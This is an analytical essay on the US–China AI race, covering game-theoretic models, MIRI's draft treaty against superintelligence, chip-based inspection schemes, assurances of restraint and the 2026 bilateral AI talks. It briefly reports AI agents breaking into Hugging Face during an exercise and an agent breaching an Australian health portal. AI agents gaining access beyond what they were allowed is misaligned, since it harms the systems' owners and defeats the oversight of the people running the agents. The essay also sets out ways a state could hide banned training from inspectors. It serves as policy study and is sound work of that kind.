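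In their example, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the government regards Chinese dominance as no better than human extinction, it builds. To change that decision, an agreement would have to bring the chance of China building superintelligence below 10 per cent.

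Katzke and Futerman reply that checks on compliance need not be perfect, because the confidence a state needs falls as mutual restraint becomes more valuable compared with mutual racing. In the RAND example, a state should hold back if it is at least 67 per cent sure its rival will too when c is 30, but only 33 per cent sure when c is 60. They are right, but they also assume that states see domination by a rival as a worst-case outcome, which raises the required confidence again.

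They admit that arms control for AI in general would probably fail, since its civilian and military uses look alike and inspectors would learn too much. They are more hopeful about superintelligence because a project to build it would need conspicuously large data centres, and no economy yet depends on it. There is less reason for hope if companies develop increasingly capable commercial models in the same buildings.

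*Against racing to AGI* reaches the same ordering of outcomes, with mutual restraint best and restraint against a racing rival worst. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) takes a bleaker view, describing the race as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side values its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. This calculation leaves out catastrophe, because strategic defeat seems immediate and misalignment remote. Racing is then the best choice, so the result depends on whether governments really think this way.

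*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states race even when they expect a loss, because they expect to lose more by coming second. It concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged, and cites the acceleration of American and Chinese research as evidence. That acceleration cannot settle the argument, because states in a trust dilemma would also keep racing as long as each expected the other to. A better test would be how each country acted when it had good evidence that the other had stopped, but neither has had such evidence yet.

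### Which beliefs would have to change

Mutual restraint requires both governments to believe that a hurried AGI is dangerous. If one country in the RAND example puts c at 30 and the other at 10, the second accelerates whatever the first does, and the first then accelerates too. Each government also needs to know that the other shares its fear, so warning only Washington or only Beijing would not be enough.

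A smaller first-mover advantage would also help. Raising B from 20 to 60 halves the threshold for c from 20 to 10. A leading country could try to shrink the advantage by promising to share the benefits of AGI, but that promise would run into the commitment problem. Restraint is also easier if governments think cutting corners would gain them little time. If x were 0.45 instead of 0.25, the threshold would fall from 20 to 4.

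*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that the most important of these beliefs, about how much harm losing control would do, is already changing. It cites expert statements, government actions and opinion polls, including one in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was shown to be safe and controllable. Polls are weak evidence of what the American and Chinese governments believe. Two of the paper's seven authors are also affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which in 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

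### Unequal states, firms and the option to attack

Roussel and colleagues also drop the assumption that the two countries are equally strong. In their model, a country that races accepts a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, while one that pauses gives up some speed for maximum safety. Racing is most tempting when the countries are nearly level. When one has a clear lead, it may prefer to pause, but this may encourage the laggard to race because it is the laggard's only chance to overtake. In the model, restraint is also more likely when nobody is sure superintelligence is possible, so a breakthrough that removed the doubt could make an agreement harder to keep.

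Abraham and colleagues assume that governments control the pace, but private companies do most of the AI development. A company that ignores harm to everyone else has a much lower c than its government, so two governments could be in a trust dilemma while their companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Grace pointed out in TIME that whether Meta beats Microsoft may matter little to most people but can matter a great deal to investors and researchers.

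More participants make trust harder. In the RAND example with c at 30, a country should hold back only if it is at least 67 per cent sure that its rivals will too. A country that is 90 per cent sure of a single rival meets that threshold. But if it has four rivals, is 90 per cent sure of each independently, and would regret holding back if even one of them raced, it can be only about 66 per cent sure that all four will hold back, which is just too low.

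The RAND model of 2025 also leaves out the option to attack. A country that sees its rival accelerate can only join the race or fall behind. If it could also attack, the rival might be less willing to cheat, as advocates of deterrence by sabotage hope. But a government might wrongly believe that its rival had cheated, and the option to attack means this mistake could start a war rather than just a race that both sides wanted to avoid.

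## A draft treaty against superintelligence and its cost in sovereignty

Two governments that both fear a hurried AGI may keep racing if neither can tell whether the other has stopped. A treaty with inspections could let each check on the other. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a fifteen-article draft of such a treaty, along with the reasons for each article and the older treaties it borrows from.

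Scher and colleagues think that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify a halt, possibly for decades. Readers who put the danger far lower will find most of the draft's sacrifices excessive. The draft still shows in detail what a state would have to accept under a ban that its rivals could check. Scher and colleagues concede that governments lack the political will to sign it today. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a gradual path that starts with joint promises and limited exchanges of information.

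The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council. Each would have a veto, whereas Bernard Baruch's plan for atomic energy would have removed the veto over punishment. The council would oversee a Coalition Technical Body, which would keep the registers, check the chips and revise the technical limits. Other countries could join, but the United States and China could amend the treaty without their consent.

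### What a member gives up

| Provision | Authority or secrecy given up | Danger it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on training | The choice of how powerful a model its companies or army may train | Someone builds superintelligence, deliberately or by accident |
| Register of chips | Secrecy about how many AI chips it has and where they are | Hidden data centres |
| Control of chip production | Freedom to expand its chip industry and to sell to non-members | Stockpiling, and supply to countries outside the treaty |
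| Checks on chip use | Secrecy about what its data centres do | Banned training in a declared data centre |
| Limits on research | Freedom to fund, publish and teach some computer science | New methods that need too few chips for inspectors to notice |
| Inspections and protection for informants | The power to keep foreigners out of a suspected site or to punish those who tell them about it | Secret state projects |
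| Action against violators | The right to treat some attacks on its AI facilities as aggression | Open defiance |
| Terms of withdrawal | Its AI chips and chip-making equipment, if it leaves | Joining to build up an industry, then leaving to race |

The training limits count floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs while it trains a model. Anyone could use up to 10<sup>22</sup> operations without permission. Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, the developer would have to show inspectors all its code and data and use only methods on an approved list. An on-site American inspector and an on-site Chinese inspector would each have to approve the work in writing, even if the developer was a university in a third country. Members would ban larger training runs, except for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars.

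The upper limit is below what developers already use. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. People could keep using older models above the limit but could not retrain them heavily.

Outsiders cannot see computation, so the draft relies on counting chips. Within 120 days, each member would have to declare every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a monitored facility. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 running at half its top speed performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, which gives these training times:

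| Number of H100 chips | Time to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years |
| 1,000 | under 3 hours | 12 days |
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | under 3 hours |

A small unregistered cluster would therefore take impractically long to break the ban, but a large registered one could do it in an afternoon. So members would have to accept continuous checks on what their chips are doing, as well as registering them. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

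Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Members could normally sell AI chips to one another but not to outsiders. This would be a large American concession, since the United States currently restricts such sales to China. Both powers would have to approve sales of chip-making machines, so Washington could still stop China from buying the equipment to make its own advanced chips.

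The research rules cover better ways to train general-purpose AI, training spread across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips and new ways to make them. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and the main chip companies have about a million employees.

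If someone reported a secret project, the council could order an inspection, and the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours. Each country would have to accept up to 20 such inspections a year. Members would also offer asylum to informants from other countries. But the council would need consensus to order an inspection, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. Blocking one would look suspicious but leave the accuser without proof.

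### Permission to attack

The enforcement article lets any member act on credible evidence that someone, inside or outside the treaty, is trying to build superintelligence. Unless time is short, the member must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that it may sabotage the project, seize the chips or bomb the site. It must explain its reasons publicly, limit harm to civilians where practical, and stop once the danger has passed. It may not use the action to take territory or overthrow a government.

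In return, the other members promise not to treat such an attack as aggression and not to retaliate. The council reviews each attack afterwards, but its decisions again need consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. Between those two countries, the article would amount to written permission for the kind of sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to threaten. That might make an attack less likely to lead to war if the country under attack agreed that it had broken the rules, but it would probably deny doing so.

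The MIRI Technical Governance Team compares the treaty's members to a defensive military coalition. The comparison works less well for countries that never joined, because they have not agreed to the ban or to the use of force against them. They would also lose access to AI chips and advanced chip-making equipment. The members cannot settle among themselves whether an attack on such a country could be legally or ethically justified.

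A member could leave on 12 months' notice, but only after destroying or handing over its larger chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues found no close precedent for this. They were thinking of North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on to build nuclear weapons despite sanctions. A government that joined would give up the option of returning to its old position if the treaty failed.

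### Why inspection is hard to accept

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, start from a puzzle like Fearon's. Arms races are expensive, so rivals should prefer to agree on limits, yet they rarely do. Fear of cheating does not fully explain this, since a state could always let in enough inspectors to prove its good faith. Coe and Vaynman argue that the obstacle is that inspection thorough enough to reveal cheating may also show a rival how to attack or where the state is weak.

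An agreement therefore needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it learns. If we treat payoffs in the next period as equal to those in this one, their condition for deterring cheating becomes

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret project succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that inspectors catch it if it has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance, which the cheater loses once the project is discovered. G is the gain from success, and k is the cost of trying.

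With invented values of 100 for G, 20 for S and 2 for k, inspectors need about an 88 per cent chance of catching the project if it has a 20 per cent chance of success in each period. If its chance of success is 10 per cent, they need only a 33 per cent chance of catching it. If inspections that could catch more than 60 per cent of projects would reveal so much that the inspecting side would prefer to attack, no treaty can work in the first case, but a range of treaties can work in the second.

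Anything that slows a secret project therefore allows less intrusive inspections. This supports the draft's controls on chips, which would leave a member that cheats with less hardware. It also explains why a complete ban is harder to check than a partial one. If a treaty lets every member keep some of a weapon, a small violation matters little, but the first superintelligence might be decisive.

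Coe and Vaynman use Iraq between the 1991 and 2003 wars as an example. Saddam Hussein lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and the office that concealed his weapons programmes also handled his personal safety. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed its own people in inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman conclude that he obstructed inspectors to protect himself, even after suspending the programmes. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

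Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships but not their armies or air forces. Battleships were easier to monitor. Shipyards took years to build one and mostly worked in the open, so spies and newspapers could check compliance. Air forces were harder to monitor because a factory that made civilian aircraft could soon make bombers. Britain refused inspections of its land and air forces partly because they would have revealed how small its stocks of war material were.

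### Inspecting a data centre

Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies can probably find AI data centres with about 10,000 H100s from their size, heat and power lines. It is harder to verify what a data centre is used for, because the same chips can run a medical service or train a dangerous model. An inspector who checked this closely might also learn how a company trains its models, what an intelligence agency is working on, and which cables or cooling pumps a saboteur should damage.

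Inspectors would add little to a list of bombing targets, since satellites already show the largest sites. But the draft would make an attack easier by gathering scattered chips into fewer places, partly so that other countries could disable them if the owner breaks the rules. This is the opposite of the dispersal that Burdette and Demelash recommend. A country that meant to cheat could also destroy its rival's declared data centres and then rely on its own hidden ones.

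Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspector could ease the problem by reporting only whether a state had complied. The Coalition Technical Body could be that inspector, but the draft requires it to pass everything it learns to the American and Chinese governments. Scher and colleagues expect, probably rightly, that both governments would insist on judging the evidence themselves. The requirement still gives up much of the protection a neutral inspector could offer.

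They do propose several checks that would reveal less:

- Training a model requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished one does. Inspectors could require slow connections between chips, which would prevent most training without anyone reading the data.
- They could measure a building's power use, heat and network traffic from outside.
- The owner could declare what its chips had done, and inspectors could have a sample of that work run again to see whether the results matched.
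- Military and intelligence sites could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors.

Inspectors might need to see only a small sample of the computing jobs an owner declares. Suppose the owner has disguised banned training as ordinary work in 5 per cent of them. If inspectors rerun 60 jobs chosen at random, they have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one disguised job (1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup>). The owner could keep the rest private. But this works only if the declarations account for everything the chips did, so inspectors also need an independent measure of how hard the chips were working.

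No rival governments have yet relied on such methods for AI. Scher and colleagues say the research is at an early stage. They cite a 2024 estimate that tamper-resistant controls built into chips would take two to five years to develop, and by late 2025 they knew of no significant progress. Until such controls exist, they expect inspectors would have to be on site or the chips would have to stay off.

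The draft also has a gap that has probably widened since it was written. Its checks mainly distinguish training a new model from running an old one. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that running existing models could speed up work on superintelligence much. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI coding agents now do a crucial part of AI engineering. If running an approved model can also help to design a better one, inspectors would need to know what people were using it for, which would reveal far more than checking cables and power meters does.

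### Two treaties that states accepted

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors. A country that suspected another could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but little proof until a senior scientist defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted to the programme in 1992.

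The United States could accept such a weak treaty because it had little to lose. President Nixon had already given up biological weapons in 1969, when his advisers saw little military use for them, and American nuclear forces would still deter an attack if the Soviet Union cheated.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The missiles were mobile and could evade detection by satellites, so the two countries needed inspections. In the first round of talks, the United States asked for access to any missile site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised they could not accept such inspections either, because of what Soviet inspectors would see.

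In the second round, Coe and Vaynman write, the negotiators designed inspections that disclosed less. The Americans proposed continuous monitoring at one missile factory, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Inspectors could weigh large vehicles at the gate and x-ray some of them, but could not enter the factory. Soviet political leaders also concluded that their generals were objecting more to hide inefficiency than to protect the country.

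The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, about two-thirds of them Soviet. Inspections ended in 2001, after the agreed thirteen years. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned missile, and withdrew in 2019. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, could build such missiles freely. In 2025 Russia announced that it would no longer observe the limits either. The dispute began after inspections ended, so it is poor evidence that inspections fail, but it shows that an agreement between two powers can become harder to keep when a third power outside it grows stronger.

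These cases suggest four conditions under which governments accept limits:

- **Rough parity.** The INF Treaty left both sides with none of the banned missiles. Scher and colleagues admit that their draft would cost the United States its technological lead. China, for its part, would have to accept an American veto over its purchases of chip-making machines.
- **Limits that the parties can check.** Missiles and battleships are easier to count than experiments in a laboratory or a computer. The draft's rules on chips come much closer to this condition than its rules on research.
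- **A shared fear.** Both sides in the INF talks worried about missiles that could reach their targets within minutes. American and Chinese leaders have not shown a comparable fear of superintelligence.
- **Safety if the other side cheats.** A secret germ laboratory or a few hidden missiles could not disarm a nuclear power. A secret superintelligence might, though Fearon doubts it.

The last condition is the hardest for AI. Members can make cheating less dangerous by making it slower, so that others have time to respond. Scher and colleagues estimate that if every country destroyed its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure. They decided against this to keep the benefits of existing AI, and accepted that a country that broke the treaty could then move much faster.

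In her 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, as summarised by New Books Network, Jane Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by changes of leadership or social unrest can also lead rivals to agree to arms control. The INF talks fit this pattern, because Mikhail Gorbachev came to power between the two rounds.

### Objections to the draft

A country could cheat by training on hidden chips. By the draft's figures, 1,000 H100s could exceed the limit on training compute in 12 days, and Scher and colleagues are unsure whether intelligence agencies could find a cluster that size. They think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The limit is deliberately low, so crossing it would not by itself produce a dangerous model. The same 1,000 chips would need about four months to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a level GPT-4 passed in 2023, and more than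 three years to perform 10<sup>26</sup>.

Scher and colleagues reply that a secret project would need many researchers and technicians, any of whom might report it, especially if they feared superintelligence themselves. But it would be risky to rely too much on such reports. The Soviet germ programme employed far more people than an AI project would need, and Western governments still waited more than a decade for a good witness. However, an AI project would use more electricity than the germ programme did, and a state could not build all its chips without foreign suppliers, at least for now.

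Falling computing needs may be a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, work that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations today would take 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years. Anyone could then do it without permission, and 16 chips could do it in a week. The draft therefore restricts research, but even if the restrictions halved the pace of improvement, the work would take only 10<sup>22</sup> operations in less than nine years. A halt of several decades would have to stop such research almost completely, even though a few people with ordinary computers can do some of it.

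Others fear that the treaty would concentrate power. Governments would know where every large group of chips was and would track many researchers, and two governments would control the rules for everyone. Scher and colleagues answer that the present race is more dangerous, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This is a good reply to people who expect superintelligence soon, but it is less reassuring to those who doubt it will come soon or who live under a government that would use the new powers against its critics. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow legal powers, openness and international control as safeguards, but a government determined to abuse the system could ignore most of them at home.

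The treaty would also delay whatever benefits more capable general-purpose models might bring. People could keep using today's models, and researchers could still build specialised systems for tasks such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs. Whether the delay is worth accepting depends mainly on how likely catastrophe is, and experts disagree widely about that.

Governments could wait for clearer evidence of danger. Scher and colleagues object that by then there would be more chips to find, possibly secret data centres, and more capable models whose everyday use would also need monitoring. Governments are more likely to share a fear of superintelligence once they have seen alarming systems, but the more intrusive inspections needed by then would make a treaty harder to accept.

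### A cartel instead of a ban

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose something much less demanding. Their earlier paper, *Dual Use Deception* (2023), examines how arms control works for technologies with both military and civilian uses. States want to limit the weapons without losing the civilian benefits. This is hard if military and civilian uses look alike, and harder still if the technology is so widespread in the economy that inspectors would have to look into everything.

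AI has both problems. In their chapter of the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place it in a "dead zone" for arms control, because checking limits on it would require prying into a country's military and economic secrets. They therefore propose first making military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. A group of leading states and companies, which they call an AI cartel, would agree on standards such as watermarks that others can verify, separate hardware for military systems, or particular safety procedures.

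Companies would have commercial reasons to join. Governments might pay more for products that met the standards, help with the cost of compliance, and shut other companies out of valuable markets. States would give up relatively little. They could still develop AI as fast as they liked and would mainly lose the freedom to disguise military systems as civilian ones.

The cartel would be most useful for preventing mistakes. A rival would be less likely to bomb a data centre that trained medical models if it could see that the centre ran only civilian systems. Clearly separating civilian from military sites would also make later limits easier to check, because inspectors could concentrate on the military ones.

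But the standards would not slow the development of superintelligence. A company could build it as a correctly labelled civilian product, and its government could take it over afterwards. Separate hardware might not reassure a rival in that case, since the same model could run on either kind. A state could also join the cartel and keep a secret military project, though it would risk losing access to the members' markets if they found out. The cartel therefore suits governments that mainly fear misunderstandings and hidden weapons, but offers much less to those that fear a rival's most capable general-purpose model, whatever its label.

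## Restraint without a treaty: unilateral assurances and the US–China dialogue of 2026

MIRI's draft treaty and the cartel that Vaynman and Volpe propose both need several parties to agree. A leading state could also try, on its own, to reassure its rivals that it would not use advanced AI to destroy them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines what the United States would have to do to make such an assurance believable.

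Patell and Guest suppose that the United States might develop powerful AI well before anyone else. Its rivals might then fear that it would "trample" them, meaning use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. They define restraint as a decision not to do this even if it became easy. Unlike binding restraint, this would limit only how the United States used its AI, not how fast it developed it.

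Patell and Guest doubt that AI will bring a decisive advantage, but a rival that expected one might attack anyway. To the complaint that reassurance would be a concession to adversaries, they reply that a preventive war would badly harm the United States even if it won. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability, even though this reduced its ability to win a nuclear war.

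The US government would make the promise, although private companies lead American AI development. The government could form closer ties with these companies or buy their systems, and foreign officials may assume that the two already work together. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers who treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as evidence of American state power.

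### What makes a promise costly enough to believe

A state can make a promise more believable by attaching a cost to it. Patell and Guest sort these costs by when the state incurs them and whether they depend on what it does later. Their examples involving troops and bases come from crises in which a state wants to show that it will fight.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example | Weakness as a sign of restraint |
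|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops | An aggressive state would pay it too |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base abroad | An aggressive state would pay it too |
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | Loss of reputation after a public pledge | The gain from breaking the promise may be larger |
| Reducible | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | Assets held in escrow | The gain may be larger, and states have little experience with such schemes |

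An invented example shows why sunk costs fail. Avoiding a preventive war is worth 50 to any American government, and an aggressive government would gain a further 100 by exploiting its rivals later. To prevent the war, a restrained government would give up as much as 50, but an aggressive one would give up as much as 150. If China sees the United States give up 40, it can't tell which kind of government it faces. A penalty that applies only if the United States breaks its promise works better, but it has to exceed 100 to stop an aggressive government from breaking it.

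A damaged reputation would probably harm the United States much less than that. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if they thought the country had gained. Foreign governments could do little to punish a state that dominated them. Patell and Guest think some deterrent would remain, because the United States might prefer to outgrow its rivals and keep its good name than to rule the world as a tyrant. They do not think this deterrent would be enough by itself.

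Escrow would give the United States a material reason to keep its word. But if AI made the country vastly richer, even a sum that is enormous today might become too small to matter. Whoever held the assets would also have to keep them from a state that could disarm any opponent.

### Promises made before a shift in power

The most serious objection is the commitment problem, which is that a promise made before a shift in power may not bind after it. American conduct today, while other countries can still do the United States great harm, is little evidence of how it would act once they could not.

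Intentions can change too. A sincere president may have an aggressive successor, or may become more ambitious when dominance comes within reach. Patell and Guest show formally that a signal that would be credible if a state's aims were fixed can fail if those aims might change.

The only measures that would fully solve both problems are what they call foreclosure guarantees, which would make trampling impossible. American AI systems would either lack the necessary abilities or refuse to use them, even if the government ordered it. Patell and Guest admit that this would be very difficult:

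- Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably. Anyone who holds a model's parameters can also cheaply undo the training that taught it to refuse.
- Rivals would need to confirm that every known system was safe and that the United States had no hidden ones.
- A system that did only ordinary scientific research might make discoveries that the United States could turn into weapons.
- A safe system might help to build an unsafe successor. Developers could try to make each system refuse unless its successor had the same guarantee, but they might then be unable to correct a mistake in the systems' aims. Someone could also use the method to make bad principles permanent.

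Confirming that the United States has no hidden systems would require much the same inspections that make the draft treaty hard to accept. To give a guarantee strong enough to survive a shift in power, the United States might therefore have to give up as much secrecy as it would under a treaty, and China would accept no limits in return.

### Why modest reassurance might be enough

Patell and Guest concede that their measures would probably not fully reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. But real governments are less certain. They may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will gain it, or that the United States would use it against them.

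A hypothetical rival will risk war if it sees more than a 20 per cent chance that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and use it against the rival. If the rival is certain that the United States will gain the advantage, American assurances have to convince it that the chance of hostile use is below 20 per cent. But if it sees a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible and, if so, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will get it, the chance of an American advantage is only 30 per cent. The rival then stays at peace if it puts the chance that the United States would use the advantage against it below about 67 per cent (0.2 ÷ 0.3). If its estimate started at 80 per cent, it would need only a little reassurance.

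An assurance may also not have to be permanent, because a rival that expects to catch up within five years needs to trust American intentions only until then.

This is the most persuasive part of their argument, but the doubts would shrink as AI improved. If both chances in the example rose to 90 per cent, the rival would remain at peace only if it put the chance of hostile use below about 25 per cent. The United States would then have to provide far stronger assurances, possibly at short notice, so it would need to start work on them while they still seemed unnecessary.

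Patell and Guest suggest combining several measures that are each too weak on their own. American developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. The United States has already pledged such respect in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 joint statement with China. A developer could easily delete the new wording, but the government could create procedures that make this harder. Tamper-resistant chip controls, once they exist, might also stop anyone from training a model with especially threatening abilities.

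Regular diplomacy would also help. Diplomats can point out benefits that both countries would share, such as eradicating diseases, and can find out whether the other side believes American assurances. Private assurances prove little because a government can easily give them without meaning them, but repeating them over the years gives at least some evidence that its aims have not changed.

### Resilience in place of trust

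RAND researchers have proposed two strategies that rely more on surviving an attack. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. That promise would reassure a leading state that feared sabotage, while the one Patell and Guest describe is meant to reassure the states behind it. A stable arrangement would probably need both promises.

Mazarr does not expect the pledge to remove all suspicion, so he would support it with better intelligence about Chinese AI, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and above all resilience. The United States would hide, disperse and defend its data centres, improve its cybersecurity, and prepare essential services to keep working when systems fail. He offers this as an alternative to the threats of sabotage in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

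Mazarr's strategy assumes that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. Like Fearon, he expects delays before an AI system's discoveries have practical effects, so he thinks no single moment will give one country complete control. He worries more about a series of smaller disasters, such as a terrorist releasing an engineered pathogen or an AI-assisted attack on a power grid. Attacking Chinese data centres would do little to prevent either.

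If Mazarr is wrong about the pace, resilience would help less. It might limit the damage from an attack, but it would not help a government learn what a suddenly superior rival planned to do next. He accepts that leaders might behave differently if they faced one clear threshold beyond which they expected strategic defeat.

AGI Rideout, the strategy that Frelinger and Mueller published in April 2026, is also inspired by the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. The United States would make the AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. Frelinger and Mueller do not propose to slow the race and want the United States to keep as many options as possible for later.

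Of the three strategies, AGI Rideout would be the easiest for Washington to adopt because it requires no Chinese cooperation or foreign inspectors. But it gives China the least reassurance, since hardened data centres and new countermeasures could add to the security dilemma.

None of these strategies limits how fast AI advances, so a government that mainly feared losing control of AI would have almost as much reason to worry as before.

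### The Beijing and Washington summits

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. At their Beijing summit in May, American and Chinese officials discussed AI guardrails. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that the two sides planned a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it was "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead, and that China wanted to talk because of that lead.

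In Shanghai in July, Xi called for AI to remain under human control and for the United Nations to have an important role in governing it, according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). He also urged countries not to stretch the idea of national security too far or put one country's security above that of others. This was probably a reference to American controls on chip exports.

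After Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, the two governments published short texts with almost the same content. The ChinaTechNews article *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The governments agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due in November.

The two governments used different names for the technology. The Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence", or SI, so the American text refers to SI incidents and the Chinese text to AI incidents. Trump said that Xi liked his term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes China's foreign ministry as saying only that it "respects the US side's wording". The American name does not mean that the talks are limited to systems far more capable than people.

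### What might count as an incident

Neither government's text defines an incident. Arab48 (2026), an Arabic-language news site, noted that the White House had not named the agencies that would run the channel or explained how it would work. InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology site, reported that the White House also gave no starting date or list of the information each side would share. Before the summit, Bessent had said officials had discussed the dangers of AI agents behaving uncontrollably and of cyberattacks by non-state groups.

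Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different thresholds for an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one might be warranted if an autonomous agent gained unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson included both deliberate attacks that use AI and accidents during research. She said both leaders should be told quickly of any incident that affected the systems that control nuclear weapons.

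The choice of threshold would affect which incidents a channel covered. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during what VOA calls a safety exercise. Hugging Face is an American company, so the break-in would meet Triolo's test if the two governments included incidents that stay within one country. It might not meet Chan's, which depends on how much harm an incident does. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. A channel limited to intrusions into the United States or China would not have covered that breach, which happened in neither country.

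Bessent added in a speech on 10 November that each country would be able to alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). It is unclear how this would apply to a model that anyone can download. If criminals in a third country used a downloadable Chinese model for a cyberattack, Chinese officials might not know about it.

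He also expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. In remarks quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he warned that they should have "no illusions" about their differences.

Triolo pointed out that before the United States and China could notify each other of serious AI incidents, each government would have to require its major AI companies to report them. The two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other. They would probably need technical staff for this work.

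A working channel could keep an accident from leading to war. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power network by accident, Chinese officials might take it for an attack. A quick warning could give them time to investigate. But a government that had launched a deliberate attack could also call it an accident, so China would want evidence, such as the agent's records. The United States might hesitate to hand over records that revealed how its models worked or what its intelligence agencies were doing. Triolo therefore thinks whether the channel survives will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

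The channel would do much less to ease the fears behind preventive war. Neither government has agreed to tell the other when a laboratory automates its research or comes close to AGI, and such progress would not count as an accident.

### Shenzhen and afterwards

Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those Chinese users rent in foreign data centres. The two leaders met for about an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific countries. According to Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that they should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. In its summary of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but the governments announced no major breakthrough, according to The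 Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

Bessent announced the most specific result on American television the next day. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, gives his full remarks. Neither government included the agreement in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

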